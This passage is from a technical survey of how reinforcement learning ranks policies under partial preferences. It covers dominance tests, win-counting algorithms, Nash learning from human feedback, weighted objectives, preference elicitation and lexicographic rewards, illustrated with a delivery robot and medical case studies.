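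When the surplus covers every deficit, the transfers give the pairing of runs that Strassen's theorem guarantees. When it does not, the minimum cut identifies a set of outcomes on which the policy does worse. A designer can use this set to see what kind of utility would reverse the comparison, which here is one that scores T and S far above F and W.

An efficient test was available before the conjecture. Martin Range and Østerdal (2019), in *First-order Dominance*, study outcomes with several scores each, such as speed and safety. They describe a maximum-flow method whose running time grows with the cube of the number of outcomes. For outcomes with two scores, they give a faster algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of outcomes. If speed and safety each have 20 levels, there are 400 possible outcomes but about 138 billion increasing sets, so this algorithm is much faster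 than checking each set.

The test is also consistent with the result that constructing a compatible utility with the fewest components is NP-hard, because a designer can compare two policies under all compatible utilities without constructing any of them.

### What remains hard

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of a run, so for long runs even the single pass for a total order can take too long. An efficient test would have to work directly from a compact description of the environment, the policies and the judge's order. The flow argument doesn't provide such a test, and the conjecture may still be right for problems described this way.

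A designer can avoid the explosion if the judge's order has few levels. Equally good trajectories have the same score in every compatible utility, so the test can treat them as one outcome. In Rahmani and colleagues' garden, for example, every run falls into one of Bob's four groups, so comparing two policies takes only four increasing sets. If the robot's judge rated only speed and safety, each in whole points from 0 to 4, there would be 25 outcomes however long the trips were.

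Comparing two given policies is also easier than finding all the undominated ones. If policies can remember the whole run, the trip probabilities they can produce satisfy a set of linear constraints, so a single linear programme can check whether any policy dominates a given one. But there may be infinitely many undominated policies, since a robot can mix two of them in any proportion.

### The price of a strict standard

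A policy that fails this standard is safe to discard, because no compatible utility prefers it to the policy that dominates it. But very few policies may fail. Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, calculated the probability that one of two random distributions is at least as good as the other when all N outcomes are ranked. If every distribution is equally likely, this probability is 2/N.

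| Ranked outcomes | Chance that two random distributions are comparable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Fried's proof uses integrals, but 2/N can be derived more simply. The N differences in probability, written around a circle, add up to zero, and, ties aside, exactly one starting point keeps every running total from going negative. With random distributions, each starting point is equally likely to be that one, so it is the best outcome with probability 1/N. The same holds for the other distribution, so the two are comparable with probability 2/N. Unranked pairs can only lower this probability, because they add more increasing sets to check.

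Real policies are not drawn at random. Driving carefully on the main road dominates driving there normally, and an agent learning to make fewer mistakes may pass through many policies that dominate earlier ones. Still, the calculation shows how quickly dominance becomes harder to achieve as the judge distinguishes more outcomes.

An example from Martin Range and Østerdal shows how small a difference can block dominance. Two distributions, f and h, cover nine outcomes with three levels on each of two scores. f has a higher average on both scores and gives the worst outcome a probability of 10%, against 22% for h. Leaving out the empty and full sets, there are 18 increasing sets, and f gives at least as much probability as h to 17 of them. The exception is the set containing only the best outcome, which has a probability of 15% under f and 18% under h, so f does not dominate h. Someone who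 valued the best outcome very highly and cared little about the rest would prefer h.

In a more extreme case, one policy produces T in 11% of runs and crashes (W) in the other 89%, while another produces T in 10% and F in 90%. The judge ranks T above F and F above W. The policy that nearly always crashes is undominated because it has the higher chance of T. She would prefer it only if she considered the improvement from a crash to T more than 90 times as large as the improvement from a crash to F. Her ranking allows this, though hardly anyone would hold such a view.

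### Narrowing the range of utilities

Drago and colleagues cite computational limits in suggesting that future work look for less demanding kinds of dominance, which consider only some of the compatible utilities. The flow test weakens that reason, but the full standard also leaves many policies undominated, which is a good reason by itself.

Even a rough limit on the relative sizes of the gaps can make two policies comparable. In the three-trip example, A beats B whenever the gap between F and a crash is more than one and a half times the gap between T and F. A judge who is sure that the first gap is at least twice the second doesn't have to score the crash, because A is better under every utility that remains. In the four-trip example, suppose she is sure that no gap between neighbouring trips is more than twice as large as another. C's advantage is then at least 0.1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1,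 so C dominates D. C would still dominate D under any limit below three.

The test remains tractable if each restriction is a linear inequality on the scores. A linear programme finds the admissible utility that is least favourable to π, and π dominates if it is still ahead under that utility. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) applies this idea to options that are sets of attributes. An option's utility is a sum of terms, one for each attribute or group of attributes in a chosen family. The method infers a new preference only if it holds under every utility of this form that fits the known preferences, which a linear programme checks in polynomial time.

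Different restrictions on the admissible utilities can favor different policies. Policies G (T or a crash, with equal probability) and M (F or S, with equal probability) are incomparable when all compatible utilities are admissible. M dominates if the designer admits only weighted sums of the measured speed and safety scores, but G dominates if the designer instead adopts the weak order's assumption about the best and worst trips. Both restrictions fit the judge's ranking, so the designer has to get the restriction from the judge, or from something else known about the task, rather than adopt it because it makes more policies comparable.

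### When is there a best policy?

An undominated policy always exists when the robot has finitely many states, actions and steps. To find one, we can take any compatible utility, add up its components and choose a policy with the highest expected total. A policy that dominated this one would have a higher expected total, which is impossible. But being undominated is a weaker property than being at least as good as every other policy.

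Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, ask when an optimal policy exists without assuming that the preferences come from a reward function. In their model, the person's preferences apply directly to probability distributions over trajectories, and what happens next may depend on the whole history of the run. They call a policy optimal if, from every history that can occur, it is at least as good as any other way of continuing.

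A total preorder on the distributions does not guarantee that one policy is best at every point in a run. In one counterexample, a person counts how often the agent takes a certain action. She wants as many of these actions as possible if the run is certain to have begun in a particular way, and as few as possible otherwise. No policy can guarantee that beginning, so the best plan at the start is to avoid the action altogether. But if the run does begin that way, the best continuation takes the action at the next step, which a policy that always avoids the action cannot do.

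The missing condition is consistency, a weaker form of independence. It requires that if distribution B is at least as good as A, mixing the same third distribution into both leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that when the preferences over attainable distributions form a total, consistent preorder, some optimal policy never chooses at random. An agent can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step and picking, at each history, an action at least as good as all the others. The Bellman equations, on which most reinforcement learning relies, are the special case in which a reward function expresses the preferences.

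These conditions also cover some preferences that no reward function can express. Suppose a judge puts expected safety first and uses expected speed only to break ties. She ranks S+, the slightly faster version of S, above S, and S above F. A reward function would require some mixture of S+ and F to be as good as S. But any mixture that includes a chance of F has lower expected safety than S and is therefore worse, while S+ on its own is better. An optimal policy still exists: the fastest of the safest policies. This limitation matters less in practice, because in any one finite environment a reward function with a large enough weight on safety leads to the same choice.

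This does not help with incomparability, because the theorem assumes that the person can rank every pair of distributions or call them equally good, which is a much stronger assumption than a complete ranking of trips. Dominance under all compatible utilities is transitive and consistent, but not total. At the depot, neither the main road nor the back lane is at least as good as the other, so no policy is optimal in Colaço Carr and colleagues' sense.

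Working backwards fails as well. When actions are incomparable, there may be none that is at least as good as all the others, and picking an undominated action at each history can produce a dominated policy. Suppose the judge ranks T above F and F above W, and the robot starts at a northern or a southern depot with equal probability. Each depot has a safe route that always leads to F and a risky route that leads to T or W. The risky route leads to T 50% of the time in the north and 60% of the time in the south, and otherwise to W. At each depot, the two routes are incomparable. A robot that takes the risky route in the north and the safe route in the south gets T in 25% of runs, F in 50% and W in 25%. If it took the safe route in the north and the risky route in the south, it would get T in 30%, F in 50% and W in 20%, which is better under every compatible utility.

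## How have learning algorithms ranked policies from partial comparisons?

Dominance leaves many policies unranked, but a learning algorithm must still choose which behaviour to encourage after each round of training. Since 2011, several research groups have made this choice by counting wins. They simulate runs of two policies, or of two actions, and favour whichever produces the better run more often. This method doesn't require scoring the runs, but it needs a rule for runs that the judge cannot rank.

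### Training on pairs with a clear winner

In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues built a learning algorithm on such counts, and Fürnkranz and colleagues extended the work a year later. The algorithm needs a simulator that can start a run in any state. It begins with a random policy and repeats four steps.

1. Take a sample of states. In each one, simulate several pairs of runs for every pair of actions. One run starts with the first action and the other with the second, and both then follow the current policy.
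2. Compare the runs. If one action wins significantly more often, add that preference to the training data. Otherwise, record nothing.
3. Train a label ranker, a function that takes a state and returns a complete ranking of the actions.
4. Let the new policy choose the top-ranked action in every state, and start again.

The ranker has a separate small model for each pair of actions. Given a state, each model splits one vote between its two actions, for example 0.7 to 0.3, and the ranker orders the actions by their total votes.

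An older method, approximate policy iteration, learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared both methods on two standard control tasks with numerical rewards. In one, the agent balances a pendulum on a cart, and in the other it rocks a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. The table shows the share of sampled states from which each method could learn.

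| Task | Clear best action required | Any clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 3 actions | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum, 9 actions | 27% | 78% |
| Car, 3 actions | 32% | 45% |
| Car, 9 actions | 15% | 54% |

With more actions to choose from, the pairwise method also learned a successful policy considerably more often than the older one.

Step 2 leaves incomparable actions unranked, but the label ranker in step 3 always returns a total order, so it ranks them anyway by generalising from other states. Suppose that on dry days the delivery robot's main road leads to F and the back lane to S, so the algorithm records no preference. On icy days the main road leads to a crash, and the algorithm records that the back lane is better. Every training example for this pair of actions ranks the back lane higher, so the model will rank it higher on dry days too, although the judge has no ranking there.

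Generalising is a sensible way to fill a gap that exists only because the simulator produced too few runs. This justification does not apply to a gap caused by a conflict of values, which more runs would not close. The finished policy does not show which of its choices follow a recorded preference and which are extrapolations, so a designer who wants to know has to keep the list of undecided pairs from step 2.

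### Half a win for an unranked run

The same count can compare whole policies. One policy beats another if, when each is run once, the first policy's run is more likely to be better than worse. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, credit Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) with a racing algorithm that combines this rule with ideas from voting theory. The algorithm finds the best few policies in a group while simulating as few runs as possible.

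The racing algorithm runs inside an evolutionary search. In each round, the search draws seven candidate policies at random around its current best guess, keeps the best three and moves the guess towards them. The racing algorithm only has to identify those three. It compares every run of one candidate with every run of another and calculates each candidate's share of wins, with a margin of error. Once the margin excludes one half, the algorithm treats the comparison between those two candidates as decided. It accepts a candidate that is almost certain to be among the best three and drops one that is almost certain not to be.

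When the judge cannot rank two runs, each policy gets half a win. The rule comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Jan Hemelrijk. The racing team adopted it for convenience, because it makes the two policies' shares of the wins always add up to one. It does not change which policy is ahead, since both receive the same amount.

Suppose a fast policy produces F in 91% of runs and a crash (W) in 9%, while a slow policy produces S in 90% and a crash in 10%.

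| Fast policy's run | Slow policy's run | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | W | 9.1% | fast policy wins |
| W | S | 8.1% | slow policy wins |
| F | S | 81.9% | no ranking, half each |
| W | W | 0.9% | equal, half each |

The fast policy wins by 50.5% to 49.5%, even though about 82% of the pairs are incomparable. If the judge later decided that S is better than F, the slow policy would win 90% of the pairs. If she decided the opposite, the fast policy would win 91%.

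If the judge has no view on speed against safety because she finds F and S equally good, the crash rate should decide, and the verdict is defensible. If she finds them incomparable, letting the crash rate decide fails the small-improvement test. With a 10% crash rate for both policies, they would tie, and removing one crash in a hundred runs is enough to make the fast policy win. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, points out that this way of comparing policies treats incomparability like equivalence and calls it "a minor issue", which it is when few pairs of runs are incomparable.

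In practice, neither algorithm would detect so small a lead reliably. The racing algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality for its margins of error, and by that inequality, establishing a share of 50.5% with 95% confidence takes about 74,000 runs of each policy. The race was limited to at most 100. Fürnkranz and colleagues applied a sign test to ten pairs of runs. Such a test normally ignores pairs without a winner, and here fewer than two in ten pairs would have a winner. A one-sided test at their 10% level would record a preference only about once in a hundred attempts. The policy iteration method would therefore usually record no preference and leave the order to its ranker, while the race's result would depend largely on chance.

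If one policy dominates another in the strong order, counting wins also ranks it higher. We can match each run of the weaker policy with a run of the stronger one that is at least as good. Against a copy of itself, the weaker policy wins as often as it loses. Replacing the copy's runs with the matched runs keeps all the copy's wins, adds some more and creates no new losses, so the stronger policy wins more often than it loses.

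### Contests that go round in a circle

Unlike dominance, counting wins can produce a cycle in which policy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, even if the judge has ranked every trip. For example, suppose nine trips are numbered from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies chooses among three of them with equal probability.

| Policy | Possible trips | Beats | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
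| X | 2, 4, 9 | Y | 5/9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 | Z | 5/9 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | X | 5/9 |

X beats Y in five of the nine equally likely pairs of trips, because X's trip 9 is better than all of Y's trips and X's trips 2 and 4 are better than Y's trip 1. The other two contests also end 5 to 4. Each policy beats one of the others and loses to the other, so none is best by this standard, and no single score per policy can reproduce these results.

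Weng lists three responses to this problem. The simplest is to assume that no circles occur. The researchers who introduced "duelling bandits", a simpler problem with a single repeated choice, made this assumption. The other two responses are to borrow a voting rule and to let the agent choose among policies at random.

The racing algorithm ranks policies by Copeland score, a voting rule that counts how many other policies each one beats. X, Y and Z each have a score of 1, so they tie. The Smith set is the smallest group of policies whose members all beat every policy outside the group. If we add a policy that always crashes, an outcome worse than any of the nine trips, the Smith set is still X, Y and Z. Members of the Smith set always have higher Copeland scores than other policies, because each member beats every policy outside the set, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders.

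Copeland scores also depend on which other policies are compared. If an exact copy of Z joins the original three, Y beats two policies, while X, Z and the copy beat one each. The algorithm therefore ranks Y first, although X beats Y. An evolutionary search draws its candidates from around a single guess, so they are likely to resemble each other.

The racing team proved that, with high probability, the algorithm selects the whole Smith set if there is room for it, and otherwise selects only members of it. The proof assumes that each candidate can make enough runs and that no contest is exactly even. Exactly even contests arise easily when runs are incomparable, though the team considered them very unlikely in practice. For example, if one policy always produces F and another always produces S, they split every pair of runs, so their contest stays exactly even however long the race lasts.

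X, Y and Z beat one another in a circle, but none of them beats a random choice among the three. Suppose the robot picks each with equal probability before each run. Against X, its chance of winning is the average of 1/2 (if it also picked X), 4/9 (if it picked Y) and 5/9 (if it picked Z), which is 1/2. The same holds against Y and Z.

The contest between policies is a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and tries to produce the better run. A randomised winner is a mixture of policies that wins at least half the time, counting half-wins, whatever the opponent picks. With finitely many policies, the minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Theorists also call it a maximal lottery, a von Neumann winner or a minimax winner. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses it for cases in which each person has a consistent ranking but the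 group's combined preferences form a cycle. Buffet and colleagues report that Gilbert and colleagues introduced the concept to preference-based reinforcement learning in 2015 and added a learning algorithm a year later.

No policy in the game dominates a randomised winner, because a policy that did would beat it. But there may be many randomised winners. If the robot can only produce F or S, every policy splits evenly with every other, so always choosing F, always choosing S and tossing a coin are all randomised winners.

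### The cancer-treatment experiments

Both groups tested their algorithms on simulated cancer patients, using a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2009. Each patient has a tumour size and a level of toxicity, the harm done by the drug. Every month for six months, the policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The maximum dose shrinks the tumour by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6, while a dose of 0.1 grows the tumour by 0.48 and lowers toxicity by 0.48. High toxicity also makes the tumour grow faster, and a large tumour raises toxicity. The risk of death rises with both. A patient's chance of dying in a month is 13% when tumour size and toxicity are both 1, and 63% when both are 2.

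Zhao and colleagues' reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and they noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Cheng and colleagues replaced the function with a partial order on treatments:

- If the patient survives one treatment and dies under the other, survival is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its highest toxicity and its final tumour size are both no larger.

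Calling two deaths incomparable is odd, since most people would call them equally bad. But the label doesn't affect these algorithms, because both handle incomparable and equally good runs the same way.

Fürnkranz and colleagues trained their policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. They compared it with four policies that always gave the same dose (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0) and one that chose among these doses at random every month. None of the six policies was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size, as expected when reducing one raises the other. A mixture of the constant-dose policies could improve on the random policy on both measures, but no mixture could improve on the learned policy on both. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate, by a statistically significant margin.

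These are weak baselines because none adjusts the dose to the patient's condition. The racing experiments also included stronger ones: the same evolutionary search with numerical rewards, the standard reward-based method SARSA(λ), and preference-based policy iteration. Each method trained on 10,000 simulated treatments and its policy was tested on 300 patients, with the whole procedure repeated 100 times. No other method beat the racing algorithm on both toxicity and tumour size, or on those two measures and deaths together. SARSA(λ) learned fastest. With fewer than 4,000 training treatments, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the reward-based ones.

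Many patients died in this version of the task, so many comparisons were uninformative. If a share p of patients dies, at least p² of the pairs of treatments are incomparable. The team repeated the experiment with a lower risk of death, about 0.7% a month instead of 13% for a patient whose tumor size and toxicity are both 1. The preference-based methods again had the best survival rates, but they collected no more reward than the constant and random doses. The team concluded that the reward function did not capture the real aim.

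That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not show that comparisons improve learning. The partial order puts survival above everything else, while the reward function lets a smaller tumour compensate for some risk of death. The two kinds of learner were therefore optimising different objectives, and each did well on its own. A larger penalty for death might have given the reward-based learners a similar survival rate. The experiment does show that a designer can get a sensible treatment policy without choosing that penalty. The racing algorithm also did well even though the team had tuned the shared settings for its reward-based rival.

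### Training language models by contest

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues made the randomised winner a training goal for language models. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, a preference model can represent circles. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), circles are routine in the combined judgements of many people and in those of language models.

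Training then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve by changing her own. For policies π and π′, the usual objective is

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The first player tries to maximise J and the second tries to minimise it. P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that π's answer is preferred to π′'s. KL measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, and τ sets the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, an equilibrium strategy is a randomised winner.

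Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training needs only one player. Their algorithm samples several runs from the current policy, compares each pair and gives each run a reward equal to its share of wins. They proved that the average of the policies produced during training approaches a randomised winner. On simulated robot tasks, the algorithm learned from fewer samples than methods with a reward model. It also found the right mixture of options when the combined preferences of several groups formed a cycle, while the reward-model method always settled on a single option.

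If the robot samples one run each of T, F, S and W, and each incomparable pair counts as half a win for both runs, then T gets a reward of 1, F and S get 0.5 each, and W gets 0. If S+, the slightly faster version of S, joins the sample, it gets 0.625, F still gets 0.5, and S drops to 0.375. F's reward is now between those of S and S+, although the judge has not ranked F against either.

### Is incomparability the same as an even split?

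A preference model does not distinguish incomparability from an even split. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) states the standard assumption that the two answers' probabilities of winning add up to one, which leaves no probability for "neither". In Swamy and colleagues' version, the scale runs from −1 to 1 and an even split scores 0, with no separate score for incomparability.

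| Contest | First wins | Second wins | Equally good | Incomparable | First policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S against an identical trip | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| F against S | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| G (T or a crash) against M (F or S) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A group in which half the people firmly prefer F and half firmly prefer S would also produce 50%. Swamy and colleagues recommend a random mixture for this kind of disagreement because it doesn't consistently disappoint either half. Their argument doesn't apply to a single judge who cannot rank the two trips, because there are no opposing groups to disappoint.

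A single probability of one half is ambiguous, but a preference model stores a separate probability for each pair, so it preserves the pattern across several pairs. It can exactly reproduce the judge's forced answers about S, S+ and F, which the Bradley-Terry model could not fit. A designer can then apply the small-improvement test to the stored probabilities.

Training uses only part of this information. Suppose the robot can produce F, S or S+, the judge always ranks S+ above S, and incomparable pairs count half. The randomised winners are then all the mixtures of F and S+, so the judge's ranking rules out S but doesn't determine how often the robot should choose F. If training proceeds by small proportional steps, without a penalty, that depends on the starting shares. When all three trips start with equal shares, S+ takes over the whole share of S, and the robot ends up choosing S+ in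 two-thirds of runs and F in one-third. If training starts with equal shares of F and S+ alone, each keeps one half.

If the preference model gives F exactly a 50% chance of beating S, changing the mixture does not affect the chance of winning, so the penalty keeps the robot at the reference model's proportions. This is more cautious than picking one of the two, though the proportions come from earlier training and not from the judge.

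However, if the preference model learns a chance lead of 53% to 47% for F, the only randomised winner is to choose F every time, just as with a reward model. A penalty reduces this effect. With τ = 0.1 and a reference model that chooses F and S equally often, the trained policy would choose F about 57% of the time. Swamy and colleagues' algorithm can also avoid the problem by collecting fresh comparisons throughout training, so that an accidental lead does not persist.

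### What the newer methods do in practice

The experimental evidence for contests is mainly about average quality. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, in Munos and colleagues' summarisation test, a large language model preferred the summaries of one equilibrium-trained model to those of a reward-trained one 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues cautioned that the preference model and the reward model might have differed in quality, and that they had not tuned the methods thoroughly. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) cites a comparison on RewardBench, a test of how well models predict preferences. In that comparison, the preference models consistently did better than Bradley-Terry reward models trained from the same starting model on the same data.

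Much of the work since then has tried to make training more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play and proposed a modified method whose final policy, not just the average, provably approaches the equilibrium. In 2026, *Towards General Preference Alignment* extended the game to diffusion models, which are used to generate images and other data, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaced the game with a random process on a graph of pairwise preferences. Both aim to preserve circular preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* points out that optimising hard against a preference model can still exploit its errors, just as it can with a reward model.

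Practical versions can lose much of what the theory preserves. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset et al., 2024), which in theory finds a randomised winner from pairwise preferences. The practical version instead samples several answers from the model and adds one from a stronger teacher model. Another language model then rates each answer on a fixed list of criteria. The algorithm keeps only pairs with a large enough difference in ratings and trains on them with direct preference optimisation.

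Three rounds of this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for answer length, from 31.7% to 45.3% on a standard benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, in 2024, with GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o's bias toward answers like its own. Changing the required difference in ratings moved the win rate by at most 2.4 percentage points.

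The practical version again gives each answer a single score, which the preference model was meant to replace. If the rater gives F and S similar ratings, the pair drops out of training, as unranked pairs did in the 2011 algorithm. If the rater happens to put more weight on speed, F gets a much higher rating and the pair enters the data as a clear win for F.

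## What further information or rule can settle the choice?

Counting wins always produces a policy, but when the judge cannot rank F and S, the result depends on the crash rate, the starting mixture or a chance lead. A designer who wants a better reason for the choice has to add something that the judge's ranking does not contain, such as a rate of exchange between speed and safety, an order of priority, further answers from the judge, or a rule for acting without any of these.

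### Weights

The usual remedy is scalarisation, which gives each objective a weight and adds up the weighted scores. If the weight on safety is w and the weight on speed is 1 − w, F scores 4 − 2w and S scores 2 + 2w. The robot takes F when w is below 0.5 and S when it is above. At the depot, the main road averages 3.6 for speed and 3.0 for safety, while the back lane scores 2 and 4, so the robot takes the back lane only when the safety weight is above about 0.62.

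A weight such as "safety counts for 60%" means little unless the scales of the scores are also specified. If the designer doubles every speed score, the weight at which the choice switches from F to S rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although no trip has changed. If a crash scores −20 on both objectives instead of 0, the back lane wins at every weight. Some methods also contain weights that nobody chose. Drago and colleagues, for example, model how likely a judge is to call one option better, call the two equally good or call them incomparable. In their model, the chance of a clear preference rises with the sum of the gains on all objectives, which weights them equally.

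A weighted sum can also rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose a third trip scores 2.9 on both speed and safety. It is undominated, since it is safer than F and faster than S. But it is never chosen, because either F or S has a weighted sum of at least 3 whatever the weights. In *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, Lizotte and Laber (2016) describe the same problem with medical treatments. Two extreme treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a moderate one scores (4.9, 4.9). Many patients might prefer the moderate treatment, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum.

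Letting the robot choose at random closes this gap, at least on average. Tossing a coin between F and S gives an average of 3 on both objectives, which beats 2.9. If every such mixture is allowed, the achievable averages form a convex set (one without dents), so weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front. A good average is enough for a company whose robots make thousands of trips, but a patient takes only one treatment, and a coin toss would give her one of the two extremes rather than a moderate treatment.

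Even on a convex front, weights cannot single out every policy. At a safety weight of 0.5, F, S and all their mixtures score 3, and at any other weight either F or S alone scores highest. A company that wanted 70% of its trips to be S could not get that mix by setting a weight.

### Judging under stated weights

A designer who does not know which weights to use can learn a reward that works for all of them. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) ask a person to compare two clips under a stated set of weights. For instance, the robot's judge would pick F if told that safety counts for 30%, and S if told that it counts for 70%. Stating the weights removes the incomparability, because any fixed weights put all the clips in a complete order.

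The method fits a reward with one component per objective by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to weighted sums:

P(S ≻ F, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(w·R(F) − w·R(S)))

Here w is the list of weights, R(F) and R(S) are the lists of component scores, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The weight at which her answers change shows how F's lead in speed compares with S's lead in safety. If they change at 0.5, the two leads must be equal. The method then trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, so an operator can raise the safety weight in bad weather without retraining the robot.

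Mu and colleagues prove that trying every weighting of the objectives recovers the Pareto front if it is convex. For other fronts, they put all the weight on one objective at a time and discard a policy only if another beats it on every objective. This test keeps the trip that scores 2.9 on both objectives. As published, it also keeps F when T is available, because the two tie on speed, whereas the usual definition of dominance would discard F.

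Mu and colleagues tested their method using a program that knew the true rewards and answered in place of a person. They compared it with the same learning algorithm trained directly on those rewards. Averaged over random weights, their method did about as well on three standard test problems and better on a simulated energy store and a simulated motorway. The program's answers came from the true rewards, so they added no information about what anyone wanted. Where the method did better, the learned reward was presumably just easier to train on.

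Each round of feedback for this method used 3,000 judgements, one for each of 300 pairs of clips under each of ten sets of weights. At the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took per question, one round would take a person about two and a half to four hours. The questions would also be harder, because a person who is told that safety counts for 70% has to decide what scale the percentage refers to. Somebody still has to set the weights before the robot leaves the depot.

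### Finding the person's own weights

People find it easier to compare two options than to put numbers on them, and their comparisons are more consistent over time, according to *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018). That suggests working out a person's weights from her comparisons instead of asking her to state them. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023), Shao, Cohen and colleagues give a procedure with a guarantee. They assume that she has fixed weights, even if she cannot name them, and that the designer knows how the environment behaves.

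Their procedure asks about whole policies, because comparisons of single trips cannot show whether she prefers a mixture of good and bad runs to reliably mediocre ones. It presents each policy as a short list of trips with probabilities, to make it easy to grasp. For example, one route to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the underground always takes an hour. With k objectives, k + 1 trips are enough to match the policy's average on every objective exactly. The list may not match other features of the policy, such as how often it crashes.

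If the judge prefers S to F, the designer learns only that the judge's safety weight is above 0.5. To find out how far above, the designer mixes the preferred option with doing nothing, which must score zero on every objective. Suppose the judge's hidden safety weight is 0.75, so that S is worth 3.5 to her and F is worth 2.5. The designer offers her a choice between F and a robot that makes trip S in a certain share of runs and stays in the depot in the rest.

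| Share of runs with trip S | Value of the mixture | Value of F | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.5 | F |
| 75% | 2.63 | 2.5 | the mixture |
| 62.5% | 2.19 | 2.5 | F |
| about 71% | 2.5 | 2.5 | cannot tell them apart |

Each question halves the remaining range. At the end, F must be worth about 71% as much as S, which is true only if the safety weight is 0.75.

For k objectives, the number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in value that the person notices. The bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of her best policy shrinks only with the cube root of ε, so to halve the bound, she would have to notice differences one-eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

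The procedure has a more serious difficulty with incomparability, because it treats "indistinguishable" as "nearly equal in value". For example, a judge who finds any safety weight from 0.45 to 0.8 acceptable cannot rank F and S, because F is better at the bottom of that range and S is better at the top. As soon as she is asked to compare them, the search stops, treats them as equally good and sets her safety weight to 0.5, although the midpoint of her range is 0.625.

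A designer could keep asking questions until both ends of the range are clear, which would take roughly twice as many. That would rule out every policy that loses to a single alternative at all weights from 0.45 to 0.8. It would not settle the choice between F and S, because each wins at some of the weights she accepts. If she has no exact weight, asking more questions can only establish her range more precisely.

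### Priorities with a threshold

Some judges put one objective first and use the next only to break ties, an order economists call lexicographic. Exact ties between real trips are rare, so the second objective would hardly ever matter. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) therefore treats two options as tied on an objective when their scores are close enough.

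Their method is called LORI. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains of option x over option y on the first and second objectives. The probability that x counts as clearly better on objective i is

P(better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(gᵢ − εᵢ)))

where εᵢ is the threshold for a difference that matters and αᵢ measures how consistent the person is. The same formula with −gᵢ gives the probability that x is clearly worse, and the remaining probability is for "close enough". With two objectives, the person picks x with probability

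P(x ≻ y) = P(better on 1) + P(close on 1) × P(better on 2).

Suppose the robot's judge puts safety first. S is 2 points safer than F, so with a threshold of 1 she would choose S. With a threshold of 3, that difference is too small to matter, and she would choose F because it is faster. The choice now depends on the threshold, as it depended on the weight before. LORI estimates the thresholds, the rewards and their order of priority from ordinary pairwise comparisons, so nobody has to state them.

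Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy. The first priority was to keep the patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and the second was to keep the tumour small. Simulated clinicians followed these priorities but acted at random half the time, and simulated experts compared 1,000 pairs of the resulting treatments. LORI then predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, against 89.1% for a single reward fitted to the same answers. Treatments from a policy trained on LORI's rewards beat the clinicians' treatments 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a policy trained on the single reward and 75.1% for the best possible policy. However, the experts followed the rule that LORI assumes, and LORI's advantage was smaller when they used a single reward instead.

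The second test used American records of liver transplants from 2019, with about 2.45 million comparisons between patients for whom an organ was available. It measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how much longer the patient would live with one. Under a single reward, about 1.6 days of extra benefit made up for each day's difference in need. LORI put need first, and when need differed by more than about 65 days, almost no amount of extra benefit could make up for it. This fits the American procedure, which offers each organ on the basis of how sick patients are and lets clinicians decline it. The result describes the procedure's priorities but doesn't show whether they are right.

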